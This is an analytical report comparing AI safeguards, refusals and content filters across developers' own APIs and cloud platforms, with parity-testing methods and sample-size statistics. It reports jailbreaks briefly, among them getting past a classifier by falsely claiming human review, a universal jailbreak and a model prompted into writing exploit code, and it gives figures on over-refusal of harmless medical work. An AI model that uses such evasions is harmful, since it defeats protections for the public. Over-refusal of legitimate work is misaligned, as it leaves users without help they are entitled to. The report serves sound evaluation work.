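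Anthropic plans to support EFS on its own services and on Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google's Agent Platform and Foundry. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that EFS entered public beta in November. AWS's abuse detection documentation still describes customer-controlled storage and keys for Bedrock as planned features.

The most important difference for safety is who learns of an alert. Under OpenAI's design, the developer learns that something is wrong and can suspend the customer. Anthropic's announcement describes alerts going to the customer and does not specify what, if anything, Anthropic learns. Alerting the customer works well if a thief has stolen a bank's key, because the bank wants to stop the thief, but it would do little if the customer were the attacker. Anthropic reduces that risk by choosing which companies are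 eligible, so the protection depends partly on how well it vets them.

OpenAI describes its system as a service for API customers and does not mention Bedrock or Azure. On Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic from OpenAI's models, and eligible customers can already ask AWS for full zero data retention (ZDR).

### Why Bedrock still limits Anthropic's program

Anthropic says it limits the Cyber Verification Program on Bedrock because Bedrock "doesn’t yet support human review of automated safety flags", which the program requires by default. But AWS says in its November documentation that its staff may review traffic from Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

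The two statements mostly concern different models. Anthropic's program covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, while AWS lists only the three Fable models as requiring human review. If a penetration tester used Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, AWS would have no stored traffic to review. Bedrock could therefore have a working review process for Fable but none for the models in the program.

This explanation fits Mythos less well. Mythos is a Covered Model, so Anthropic's 30-day rule applies to it, but AWS leaves it off that list.

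Anthropic may also want its own staff to review the flags. It decides who joins the program and can withdraw members' access, so it has a reason to see how they use the model. That would explain why customers of the Google-managed service must share data with Anthropic to join. AWS says Bedrock does not currently support such sharing. But Anthropic doesn't specify in its explanation whose staff must review the flags, and it accepts review by AWS for Fable.

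The difference in models probably reconciles the statements for Opus and Sonnet. Neither company has explained what AWS would need to add before Anthropic opened the program to all Bedrock customers.

Under the current limit, a Bedrock customer cannot join the program even if it is willing to let AWS review its traffic, but an organisation with a retention exemption can join without anyone storing its traffic. Anthropic also lets exempt organisations use the program with zero data retention on other channels.

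AWS decides on ZDR for each account and model in coordination with the developer, so exempt customers have presumably passed extra checks. But until EFS is in place, some customers can have both looser cybersecurity filters and no monitoring across requests. If someone stole one of these customers' credentials, the classifiers and the later search for misuse would both offer less protection than usual.

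### OpenAI's cybersecurity program on AWS

OpenAI's equivalent program, Daybreak, reached Bedrock without the same restriction. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 10, 2026) reported that Daybreak would have two tiers. Blue gives members GPT-5.6 Sol without its "system-level cyber guardrails", and Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for advanced vulnerability research. In testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95 percent of requests for advanced cybersecurity work.

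A day later, OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) announced both tiers on Bedrock. OpenAI describes Blue's safeguards as "tailored" to authorised defensive work, so some may still be in place. Customers must enrol with OpenAI before using the models. For GPT-5.6-Cyber, AWS also requires them to request access through their account team.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Azure. Microsoft can approve changes to its own content filter on Azure, but that filter doesn't cover cyberattacks, so Microsoft's approval is not a substitute for Daybreak.

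OpenAI accepts AWS's automated processing of flagged traffic, so a security firm on Bedrock can get a less restricted OpenAI model without an exemption from data retention. The firm would need that exemption for Anthropic's program.

OpenAI's choice is more convenient for defenders, but it relies more on the initial vetting. If the relaxed safeguards also flag less traffic, AWS will have fewer records of what vetted users do. A classifier could avoid this problem by flagging requests without blocking them, but neither company has said whether Daybreak works that way.

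### Exceptions for biology

Anthropic's cybersecurity program leaves the biology safeguards unchanged in every tier. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* told biology and chemistry researchers they would have to keep using Opus models for now, because Fable blocked professional biology and drug development questions.

The planned exception is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes as a way for professionals to use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research and development. Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government but did not say which clouds the program would cover.

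Anthropic's new program could plausibly cover Bedrock. In June, before Anthropic announced the program, AWS offered Mythos 5 on Bedrock as a limited preview for uses that included drug design and biodefence screening. Some vetted life scientists may therefore already have had access through AWS, but the preview doesn't show that the program covers Bedrock.

OpenAI documents its biology exceptions only for its direct customers. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants for their OpenAI organisation ID, if they have one, and makes the program's terms part of their agreement with OpenAI. Members must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI.

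Neither biology program mentions a cloud marketplace. A drug company that buys OpenAI's models only through Bedrock or Azure could sign an agreement with OpenAI and apply, but the terms don't guarantee that approval would change the filters on its cloud account. The company's only documented way to have fewer requests blocked is to use the models through OpenAI directly.

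## Tests that compare the same model on different services

No published test seems to send the same dangerous biology or cybersecurity requests to one proprietary model through both its developer's API and Bedrock, Azure or Vertex AI. The closest research either uses mostly harmless prompts to check whether different companies serve the same model, or compares refusals across different models without testing any of them on two services.

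### Testing whether two services run the same model

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared four of Meta's Llama models on nine companies' services, including Bedrock and Azure. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the researchers could run the models themselves and use the answers as a reference.

A model gives varied answers to the same prompt, so one pair of answers can't show whether two services run the same model. The test therefore compares two samples. Suppose a tester asks a cloud service and a reference copy to continue the same 25 Wikipedia passages, ten times each. For each passage, the test takes pairs of answers and counts the positions where both have the same character. If the service runs the same model, its answers should match the reference answers about as well as the reference answers match each other. The test measures any shortfall as the maximum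 mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between them

For example, if two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service at 14, and one of each at 10, the discrepancy is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. To check whether chance could explain it, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much.

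In trials with known changes, such as compressed weights, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent with about ten answers per prompt. More often than not, it also detected that a Llama model had received a small amount of extra training on computer code, even though the test prompts were Wikipedia passages. Extra training can weaken a model's refusals, and this kind of test might reveal such a change without anyone asking a dangerous question.

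In summer 2024, Gao and her co-authors tested 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model on a particular company's service. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Three of Bedrock's four endpoints failed on at least one set of prompts, while all four of Azure's passed. The test doesn't identify the cause, which could be compression, a watermark or a mistake in the settings. Liang, one of the co-authors, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

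These results show that customers who bought a model with the same name from two large clouds could get measurably different output. The results are more than two years old and don't describe what Bedrock serves today.

The method suits open-weight models best because anyone can run a trustworthy reference copy. For Claude or GPT, the tester would have to use the developer's own API as the reference, and the developer can change that API at any time. If the API differed from the cloud version, the tester would not know which had changed.

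Passing the test would also say nothing about classifiers, because a request to continue a Wikipedia passage would not trigger one.

### Newer ways to audit an API

Much of the later work looks for companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a dishonest provider could escape detection, for example by using the substitute for only some requests or by recognising test questions and sending those to the real model. The large clouds have little reason to do this, but if an honest cloud were partway through an update, with some servers still on an old version, the mix could be just as hard to detect.

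Some of these methods cannot work on proprietary models. The test proposed in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each answer from the service with about 100 from a reference model that the tester runs locally, according to *DiFR* (2025). Nobody outside Anthropic and its hosting partners can run Claude locally. *KBF* (2026) avoids this problem by using the official API as the reference and testing both services on recall of numerical facts.

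In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use even simpler questions. They ask a model to pick an item, such as a letter, number or colour, from a short list. Models pick some items more often than others, and these patterns differ even between models from the same company. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and checks whether the choices follow the same pattern as on the official API.

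The researchers tested this method on 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they studied in most detail, the audit was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time. Auditing Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost about 5 cents, plus 96 cents to build a reusable reference. A Bedrock customer could therefore run an audit for about a dollar, although the researchers tested the method under controlled conditions and did not audit any of the major cloud platforms.

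If Claude on Bedrock failed such an audit, its weights might still be the same as on Anthropic's own API. Miao and colleagues found that changing the settings or hidden instructions could make a service fail even when it ran the right model. *AgentProv* (2026) similarly warns that instructions added by a provider change the wording of answers, which makes raw text a less reliable sign of the model behind it.

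The closest published experiment to a safety comparison between channels tested unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used known jailbreak techniques to disguise harmful requests, then sent them to three models through their official APIs and through three resellers. Another model scored how harmful the answers were.

Scores were sometimes higher through resellers and sometimes higher through the official API. On one test, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through a reseller and 0.02 through the official API. With a different technique, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the resellers.

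The lower score may reflect a less capable model rather than better safeguards. The model that the same resellers sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 37 percent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 percent on the official API, so it may have been worse at understanding the disguised requests. Because a model that performs badly can look safe, a parity test should also check general ability.

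Zhang and colleagues found that the same model name can come with different safety behaviour. They deliberately left out documented cloud channels such as Azure OpenAI, so their results are not evidence of a problem on the major clouds.

### What RefusalBench says about the access path

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 19 models refuse biology research requests. Its 141 prompts are grouped in 47 sets of three, and each set describes much the same protein design task at three levels of risk. For example, the tasks in one set are to design a protein that binds to a human protein, one that binds to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and one that binds to a bacterial toxin.

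In May 2026, the researchers sent each prompt to each model five times, with the same short system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's request). Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6 percent for Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

After adjusting for task and risk level, the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 78 on the more cautious calculation. Weidener and colleagues attribute the difference not to the model's weights alone but to the access path, which is everything between the customer and the answer, including any filters.

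One of their arguments is that 2,218 of the 2,223 Claude refusals had the same reason code, "safety policy". This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the benchmark automatically gives that code to responses blocked by a content filter. Claude's refusals on a separate set of 15 clearly harmful prompts are better evidence. All of them came back as filter blocks, so something outside the model's ordinary text output was stopping the requests.

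The researchers also tried four other system prompts on a smaller set of questions. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate varied by only 5.6 points, while Amazon Nova Pro's varied by 86.7 points. This is consistent with a separate classifier making most of Claude's decisions, but Opus 4.7 already refused 97 percent of these questions under the original prompt, so its rate could not rise much.

The access path does not account for all the differences in refusal rates. Kimi K2.6 refused more often than any Claude model, and the evidence about Anthropic's filters does not show why.

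*RefusalBench* also cannot show whether safeguards differ between services. It used Anthropic's API, Bedrock and OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, but did not report results for any model on more than one of these routes. Any effect of the route therefore cannot be separated from differences between the models. The benchmark also counts a block by Bedrock's content filter as a direct refusal, so its headline figures combine the filter's blocks with the model's own refusals.

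The results are still useful for choosing prompts for a parity test. All four Claude models refused every prompt at the highest risk level. Those prompts would probably not reveal a slightly looser classifier on a cloud service, because both services would still block them all. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33 percent of the lowest-risk prompts, so those would be much more likely to reveal a small difference in the threshold.

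Comparing the two levels also shows whether a model refuses prompts regardless of risk. Kimi K2.6 refused 95 percent of the highest-risk prompts but also 92 percent of the lowest-risk ones. Grok 4.20 refused 82 percent of the highest-risk prompts and only 3 percent of the lowest-risk ones, so it blocked many more high-risk requests for each legitimate request it refused.

### What government testers have examined

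Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They examined several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release, and continued testing afterwards.

The testers had far more access than a customer. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with internal documents and the classifiers' scores. They found that falsely claiming a human had reviewed some content could get it past an early classifier. They also developed a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than fix only that flaw.

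This access is very useful for finding weaknesses, but Anthropic does not say that the testers used Bedrock, Vertex AI or any other cloud. A weakness in a classifier is presumably present wherever the same version runs, but the tests do not show which version each channel uses.

The same gap remains in 2026. After Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it doesn't say which channel CAISI used. The private tests of OpenAI's Astra leave the same gap.

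UK AISI's testing tool, Inspect, could help it compare Claude on Anthropic's own API with Claude on Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure, although the institute has not published such a comparison. *Fallbacks*, a page in Inspect's documentation, describes how the tool records a classifier's refusal and its category. The page also refers to using Claude through all three cloud services.

### How to run a fair comparison

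A test of whether Claude Fable 5.1 is as well protected on Bedrock as on Anthropic's first-party API must use exactly the same model version on both services, because block rates can differ greatly between versions. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, content filters blocked Fable 5 on 206 of 600 attempts and Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600. Comparing Fable 5 on one cloud with Fable 5.1 on another would therefore show a large gap even if both clouds had the same safeguards.

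The tester should also match the region, system prompt, temperature (which controls how much the answers vary), reasoning effort and tools. Both accounts need to be ordinary, because verification programs relax some filters. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tests coding agents, treats refusals and fallback as properties of the route and records which model answered each request. A parity test should do the same and turn fallback off, since an answer from a weaker model could otherwise be mistaken for one from Fable.

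Retries can also distort the results. *Permission Denied* retried refused requests only on the OpenAI route, and a refusal from Anthropic ended the trial. A service that gets three attempts will tend to answer more often than a service that gets one, even if their safeguards are identical.

Requests should alternate between the services over the same few hours. If the tester finished with one service before starting on the other, an update to the classifiers in between could look like a difference between the services.

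The tester then has to count refusals by the model, blocks by the developer's classifiers and blocks by the host's filters separately. These are easily confused. When Azure's content filter blocked a question to OpenAI's o4-mini, *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) recorded a refusal, although the model never received the question. The study noted the filter's role in its data but used the same final label as for a refusal by the model.

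*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) documents how differently the blocks can look on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini routes. Together with the clouds' own filters, a tester might have to recognise all of these:

| What the software receives | Count it as |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text that declines the request | Model refusal |
| A reply from Claude with the stop reason "refusal" | Developer classifier |
| A failed call to an OpenAI model, with a message about possible cybersecurity risk | Developer classifier |
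| An HTTP 400 error from Azure's content filter | Host filter |
| A "prohibited content" block on an image sent to Claude through Google Cloud | Host filter |
| A message that Gemini's filters blocked the request | Google's filter, where Google is both developer and host |
| A timeout or overload error | Neither; send the request again |

A test that uses only text would never trigger the image filter, which *Beyond Training* (2026) lists separately from Anthropic's safeguards.

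Even separate counts can mislead, because one safeguard can hide another. Suppose that two services run the same weights and a tester sends each of them 1,000 dangerous requests:

| | Service with a classifier | Service without one |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the classifier | 800 | 0 |
| Refused by the model | 150 | 850 |
| Answered | 50 | 150 |

In this illustration, the model refuses far more requests on the service without a classifier, but only because more requests reach it. Counting only the model's refusals would make the weaker service look safer. The number of requests answered shows the difference in protection, and the other counts help explain it.

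For an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, the tester should also record when each block occurs. In *DEPUTYBENCH*, nine of the ten blocks stopped the agent's first call to the model, before the agent had used any tools. Two services could block the same number of attacks, but one that blocked them only after the agent had copied some files would allow more harm than one that blocked them at the start.

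A company that tests safeguards by sending hundreds of requests for help with weapons may lose its account before it finishes, and publishing the prompts could help attackers. Weidener and colleagues published the classifications for their 15 most harmful prompts but withheld the prompts and the models' full answers. A tester without permission from the developer and the cloud provider could use borderline requests that the classifiers block only as a precaution. These would help reveal a difference in thresholds, but they wouldn't measure how well either service withstands a determined attacker.

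### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose, for illustration, that the first-party API blocks 95 percent of dangerous prompts and a cloud blocks 90 percent. The cloud would let through twice as many. The tester accepts a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting this one. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of independent prompts needed for each service:

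n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.925 × 0.075) + 0.842 × √(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10)]² ÷ 0.05² ≈ 435

Here 0.925 is the average of the two block rates, 0.05 is the difference between them, and 1.96 and 0.842 come from the chosen risks of error.

Smaller gaps take many more prompts to detect. By the same formula, telling 95 percent from 80 percent takes about 76 prompts per service, while telling 99 percent from 98 percent takes about 2,320. *RefusalBench* has 47 prompts at each risk level, so it could reliably detect only a large gap between two clouds.

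Sending the same prompts to both services can reduce the number needed, because the tester can compare the results prompt by prompt. In the best case, the cloud service misses every prompt that the first-party API misses, plus another 5 percent of the prompts, and about 155 prompts would be enough. If the two services' mistakes are unrelated, the tester still needs about 435.

Sending 87 prompts five times each also makes 435 requests, but repeats of one prompt are not independent. They help measure how consistently a service handles that prompt but can't replace a wide range of prompts.

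Repeats are still necessary because a model does not always make the same decision about the same prompt. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, using four temperature settings and five random seeds (the starting values for the random choices a model makes as it writes). Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts led it to switch at least once between refusing, partly helping and fully complying. Even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose its most likely next word, 5 to 12 percent of the prompts produced a change.

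Some of that variation came from the AI judge that classified the answers. Results for copyright requests varied much more than results for hacking requests. The models were far smaller than Claude or GPT and had no separate classifiers. A frontier service might be more consistent, especially when a classifier blocks the request before the model starts writing. If the classifier checks the model's answer instead, its decision can vary with the answer.

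This noise can easily look like a difference between clouds. Suppose that a service blocks a certain borderline prompt nine times out of ten. If a tester sends it once to each of two identical services, the chance that only one of them blocks it is:

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%

A good test would therefore include a control in which the tester sends all the prompts to the first-party API twice, from separate accounts. If the two runs disagree on 6 percent of the prompts, a 6 percent disagreement between Anthropic's API and Bedrock is not evidence that the services differ.

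Comparing several clouds at once also raises the risk of a false alarm. If four clouds are each compared with the first-party API at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 19 percent if the comparisons were independent. Gao and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by setting a stricter threshold for each test.

A test that finds no difference also doesn't prove that the safeguards are the same. If two services each blocked 414 of 435 prompts, both would have a measured block rate of about 95 percent. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2.8 to +2.8 percentage points, so one service could still be letting noticeably more prompts through. The tester should decide in advance how large a gap is acceptable and collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

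Any result would apply only to the versions running that day. Continuous testing is possible but hard to sustain. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that *DailyBench*, which tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

An easier approach would be to look, whenever Anthropic updates a classifier on its own API, for harmless prompts that the old version blocked and the new one allows. Sending those prompts to Bedrock every day would show roughly when AWS installed the update, without anyone making a dangerous request.

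## Blocks reported by researchers and customers

Researchers often discover a cloud's filter when it blocks text they need for other work. Most published cases come from medicine and involve OpenAI's models on Azure, where Microsoft's content filter covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. These cases show how the filter treats harmless work, but they provide little evidence of how well any cloud stops requests for help with biological weapons or hacking.

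### Medical text on Azure

*MedAlign* (2023) used GPT-4 on Azure to answer questions about patients' health records. Azure's filter kept GPT-4 from answering 44 of 303 questions (14.5 percent), probably because the records described anatomy. One phrase it rejected was about a baby who had trouble breastfeeding.

Long documents are especially likely to be blocked because one phrase can block the whole request. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one paragraph in 1,000. If its errors are independent, a record of 150 paragraphs has about a 14 percent chance of containing at least one flagged paragraph (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰). One of the systems in *MedAlign* sent each record in several pieces, so it could keep an answer from one piece when the filter blocked another.

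The loss was smaller in *Identifying incarceration status in the electronic health record using large language models*, which used GPT-4 on Azure to find mentions of imprisonment in individual emergency department notes. The filter blocked 3 of 200 notes, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

*Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes using GPT-4 to draft summaries for a group of five London hospitals. Azure's default filter blocked prompts containing language it classed as violent until the team installed a custom configuration. The paper does not report how many prompts were blocked.

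In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, Arvan, Haeri and colleagues report the same difficulty with newer models. They used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on Azure to answer patients' questions from hospital notes. Azure's filtering affected 11 cases, and trying again usually worked. The model itself refused in eight cases, all involving sensitive clinical content, and those refusals persisted. Seven of the eight came from a development set of only 20 cases, which the team ran many times.

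In the filtered cases, Azure returned neither a response nor an explanation. The filter may have been blocking the model's answers rather than the prompts, since the model words its answer differently each time and only some versions would cross the filter's threshold.

A filter that blocks few prompts overall can still block many on one subject. *The Average Patient* (2026) had language models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as simulated patients. A cloud platform's self-harm filter blocked 75 of 27,785 prompts in one part of the study, but it blocked 53 to 58 of the 450 eating-disorder prompts for each OpenAI model, or about one in eight. Gemini models on Google's platform had no such blocks.

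Some failures on Azure come from the customer's configuration rather than from safeguards. Latt, Aung and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, excluded 24 of 192 questions from one analysis because their Azure chatbot could not answer them. They had restricted it to information they supplied, from the clinic's website and Australian guidelines on sexually transmitted infections, so it declined questions that this information did not cover. Because the questions were about sexual health, a reader could easily mistake these failures for content filtering.

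### A comparison with OpenAI's own API

*IRONIC* (Anantha Ramakrishnan, Anantha Ramakrishnan and Lee, 2025), a study of sarcasm, provides a rare comparison between channels. The researchers asked GPT-4o on Azure whether social media posts with pictures were sarcastic. They set the filter to block only high-severity content, the loosest setting available without approval. The filter or the model still rejected more than 50 images from a collection of 3,413 posts. The researchers then sent those images to OpenAI's own API, which answered.

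Azure was therefore probably stricter than OpenAI's API with harmless pictures in 2025. But the researchers sent OpenAI's API only the images that had failed on Azure, and some of those might have succeeded on Azure too with a second try. They also had no way to find images that Azure accepted and OpenAI would have rejected, so the comparison could only show Azure to be stricter.

This check would be harder for medical researchers because they often cannot send patient records to another company. Carenzo and colleagues, for example, reached Azure over a private connection from inside the hospitals' secure data environment.

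| Study | Text sent to Azure | Model | Lost | Researchers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedAlign* | Questions with health records | GPT-4 | 44 of 303 | Evaluated the other 259 separately |
| *Identifying incarceration status* | Emergency department notes | GPT-4 | 3 of 200 | Left them out |
| Carenzo and colleagues | Hospital notes | GPT-4 | No count | Changed the filter |
| Arvan and colleagues | Patients' questions with hospital notes | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 | 11 cases to the filter, 8 to the model | Tried again, or used other candidate answers |
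| Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues | Social media posts with images | GPT-4o | More than 50 images, to the filter or the model | Used OpenAI's API |

*The Goldilocks Zone*, published in January 2025, suggests a possible difference in the other direction. The study tested several chatbots with 30 suicide-related queries. ChatGPT showed a policy-violation notice for 17 and GPT-4 for 11, while an institution's own GPT-4 service showed none. ChatGPT still gave supportive content in 29 of its 30 answers. The institutional service may simply not have displayed notices, and none of its answers contained harmful content.

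### Blocks on Gemini and Claude

Google's filters also interfere with research on sensitive subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to label 14 of the 600 items in *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test of whether models recognise mental health crises. The reason recorded in the logs was prohibited content.

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Gemini's safety layer refused about 1.1 percent of inputs. It refused 4.8 percent of results from searches for nudity and body exposure, and almost none from searches for gambling or dangerous challenges. The study therefore underestimated how much harmful content appeared on TikTok.

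These figures don't separate the Gemini Developer API from Vertex AI. But a customer's account can affect safeguards as much as the channel does. *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps* (2025) reported that the Gemini API left 2 percent of the study's tasks unanswered, although the tasks used standard computer vision images. The researchers could adjust the text filters, but they needed a higher-tier account to change the image filters.

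The highest rate of blocking on ordinary health questions comes from a developer's own service. For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) typed 500 common health questions into Claude Fable 5 on Anthropic's website during the first four days the model was publicly available. The safeguards sent 243 of them (48.6 percent) to Claude Opus 4.8 and cut off another 21 answers partway through. One rerouted question was whether low blood pressure can cause blue lips, though Fable 5 fully answered the same question about high blood pressure.

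Fable 5's safeguards rerouted 89 percent of questions about cancer but only 26 percent of those about mental health, whereas the blocks reported on Azure often involve violence, anatomy or self-harm. A hospital that switched from GPT on Azure to Claude might therefore have fewer problems with psychiatric notes and more with cancer records. The subject of a blocked request is also a clue to which filter blocked it.

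Adiniaev and colleagues did not test Fable 5 on any cloud, so their figures can't show whether Bedrock or Vertex AI would have rerouted or blocked the same questions. But the figures show that a first-party service can block a lot of harmless material, so a high block rate on a cloud is not by itself evidence that the cloud is stricter than the developer's own service.

### Complaints on Microsoft's forum

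Customers' posts are anecdotes, usually without logs or a comparison, but they show how hard it can be to find the cause of a block. In a November post, *Azure OpenAI*, Müller (2025) described a transcription service for psychiatrists. Azure kept blocking routine phrases, such as a note that a patient denied suicidal thoughts, even after he loosened the filters and requested an exception.

A Microsoft moderator replied that the system could not, on its own, tell a clinical assessment from a real expression of intent. The moderator suggested sending the model only redacted or approved sections, but Müller had already explained that clinicians must include these phrases in their records. He also wrote that the model sometimes "redacts" them. Azure's filter normally blocks a whole prompt or answer, so the model itself may have caused some of the problem.

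*Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* (Mujtaba, April 2026) reports that the service refused ordinary requests about medical appointments and job listings, even though Mujtaba had set the violence and self-harm filters to block only high-severity content.

That reply looks like a refusal by the model, which changing the filter settings would not prevent. Azure's filter normally returns an error or marks the answer as filtered. However, a customer's own software can turn such an error into a polite apology that reads much like a model's refusal.

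The people who answered Mujtaba disagreed about the cause. One blamed a built-in safety layer that customers cannot adjust and suggested turning off the check for prompt attacks, which is separate from the two filters he had loosened. A Microsoft moderator said GPT-5.4 models seemed more restrictive and recommended trying GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. The moderator also suggested applying for permission to disable the filter. In Müller's case, another moderator had said that Microsoft did not support fully removing self-harm protections on general-purpose services.

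According to a later reply, Mujtaba solved the problem by moving his GPT-5.4 mini deployment from Microsoft's eastus2 region to eastus. The reply lists heavy load and a staggered safety update as possible explanations for the difference, but gives no evidence for either. The new deployment may also have had a different filter configuration or model version.

The regional difference could also be due to chance. If the model randomly refused a prompt three times in ten, five attempts in a row would succeed about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵) in any region. If the difference were real, safeguards would vary even between regions of the same cloud.

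AWS customers face similar uncertainty. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* attributes refusals to the model's training, the developer's usage policies and Bedrock's own protections, but doesn't explain which of them produces the message in its title. It advises customers to confirm that the developer permits their work, then measure how often each model completes realistic tasks and whether small wording changes alter the result.

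### Why complaints mostly reveal strict filters

Someone whose harmless request is blocked has a reason to complain, but someone who gets help with a weapon has every reason to keep quiet, so the cloud provider may never learn that its safeguards failed.

Suppose one cloud wrongly blocks 2,000 more harmless requests than its competitors, and another lets through 2,000 more harmful ones. If one in 200 wrongly blocked customers posts a complaint, the first cloud gets about ten complaints and the second gets none. Anyone who judged the clouds by their forums would worry about the first and overlook the second, whose failure is more dangerous.

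The published studies have a related bias, because researchers are more likely to mention a filter if it cost them data, especially as much as a seventh of it. The reported rates are probably higher than what most users experience. Azure may also appear so often partly because hospitals use it for confidential records, so the lack of similar studies on Bedrock is only weak evidence that Bedrock blocks less.

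Deliberate audits can correct some of this bias. Adiniaev and colleagues note that independent audits of medical AI have focused on unsafe answers rather than refusals of safe questions. But those audits test for bad medical advice, so they would not reveal weak safeguards against weapons or hacking requests on a cloud platform.

The complaints are also weak evidence on whether OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity classifiers run on Azure. None of the Azure cases above involves a block on either subject, but few of these users sent anything the classifiers are meant to stop. For example, a discharge summary may mention an infection, but it wouldn't normally include a request for help growing the bacteria.

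### How to find the cause of a block

A customer needs to save the original reply before any other software changes it. The log should include the status code, error code, stop reason and any harm category, along with the model version, region and filter settings. For Vertex AI, *Beyond Training* points to Google's instructions for checking the `finish_reason` and `blockReason` fields.

Even basic error types can help show whether a filter blocked the prompt or the answer. *MultiQ&A* (2025) counted 2,293 content-filter failures among about 2.26 million answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly to ordinary quiz and exam questions. It used one error type to identify 1,212 blocked prompts and another to identify 1,081 blocked answers. The second type, `AttributeError`, is a general programming error that occurs when software looks for missing data, so a bug could also cause it.

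If the log doesn't settle the matter, the customer can repeat the request and change one thing at a time:

| What happens | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same prompt returns a filter error every time | A filter on the prompt |
| The answer is sometimes empty and marked as filtered | A filter on the answer |
| An ordinary written refusal continues after the customer loosens the filter | The model's refusal training |
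| The refusal stops when only the model version changes | Different training, or a classifier specific to that version |
| The refusal stops when the customer removes their own instructions | The customer's application |

Researchers should also report blocked items separately from wrong answers. On the logic puzzles in *EnigmaForge*, Fable 5.1 scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 attempts that the filters didn't block, but it averaged 0.023 across all 600 attempts. If one cloud filters more than another, counting blocks as wrong answers would make the same model look less capable on the first.

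## Incidents in which the channels diverged

Channels can diverge even when nobody intends it. Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5's classifiers twice in the summer of 2026, first to block more and then to block less. Both times it announced the change for its own services and told cloud customers to wait. A year earlier, three software faults had made Claude perform worse on some channels than on others.

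### How Fable 5 disappeared from every channel

Fable 5 launched on several channels on June 9, 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list it under that date, and AWS announced it the same day. Soon afterwards, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

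According to Anthropic, the US government became aware of the researchers' report and on June 12 imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return as US lifts Anthropic’s export control* reports that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees and gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

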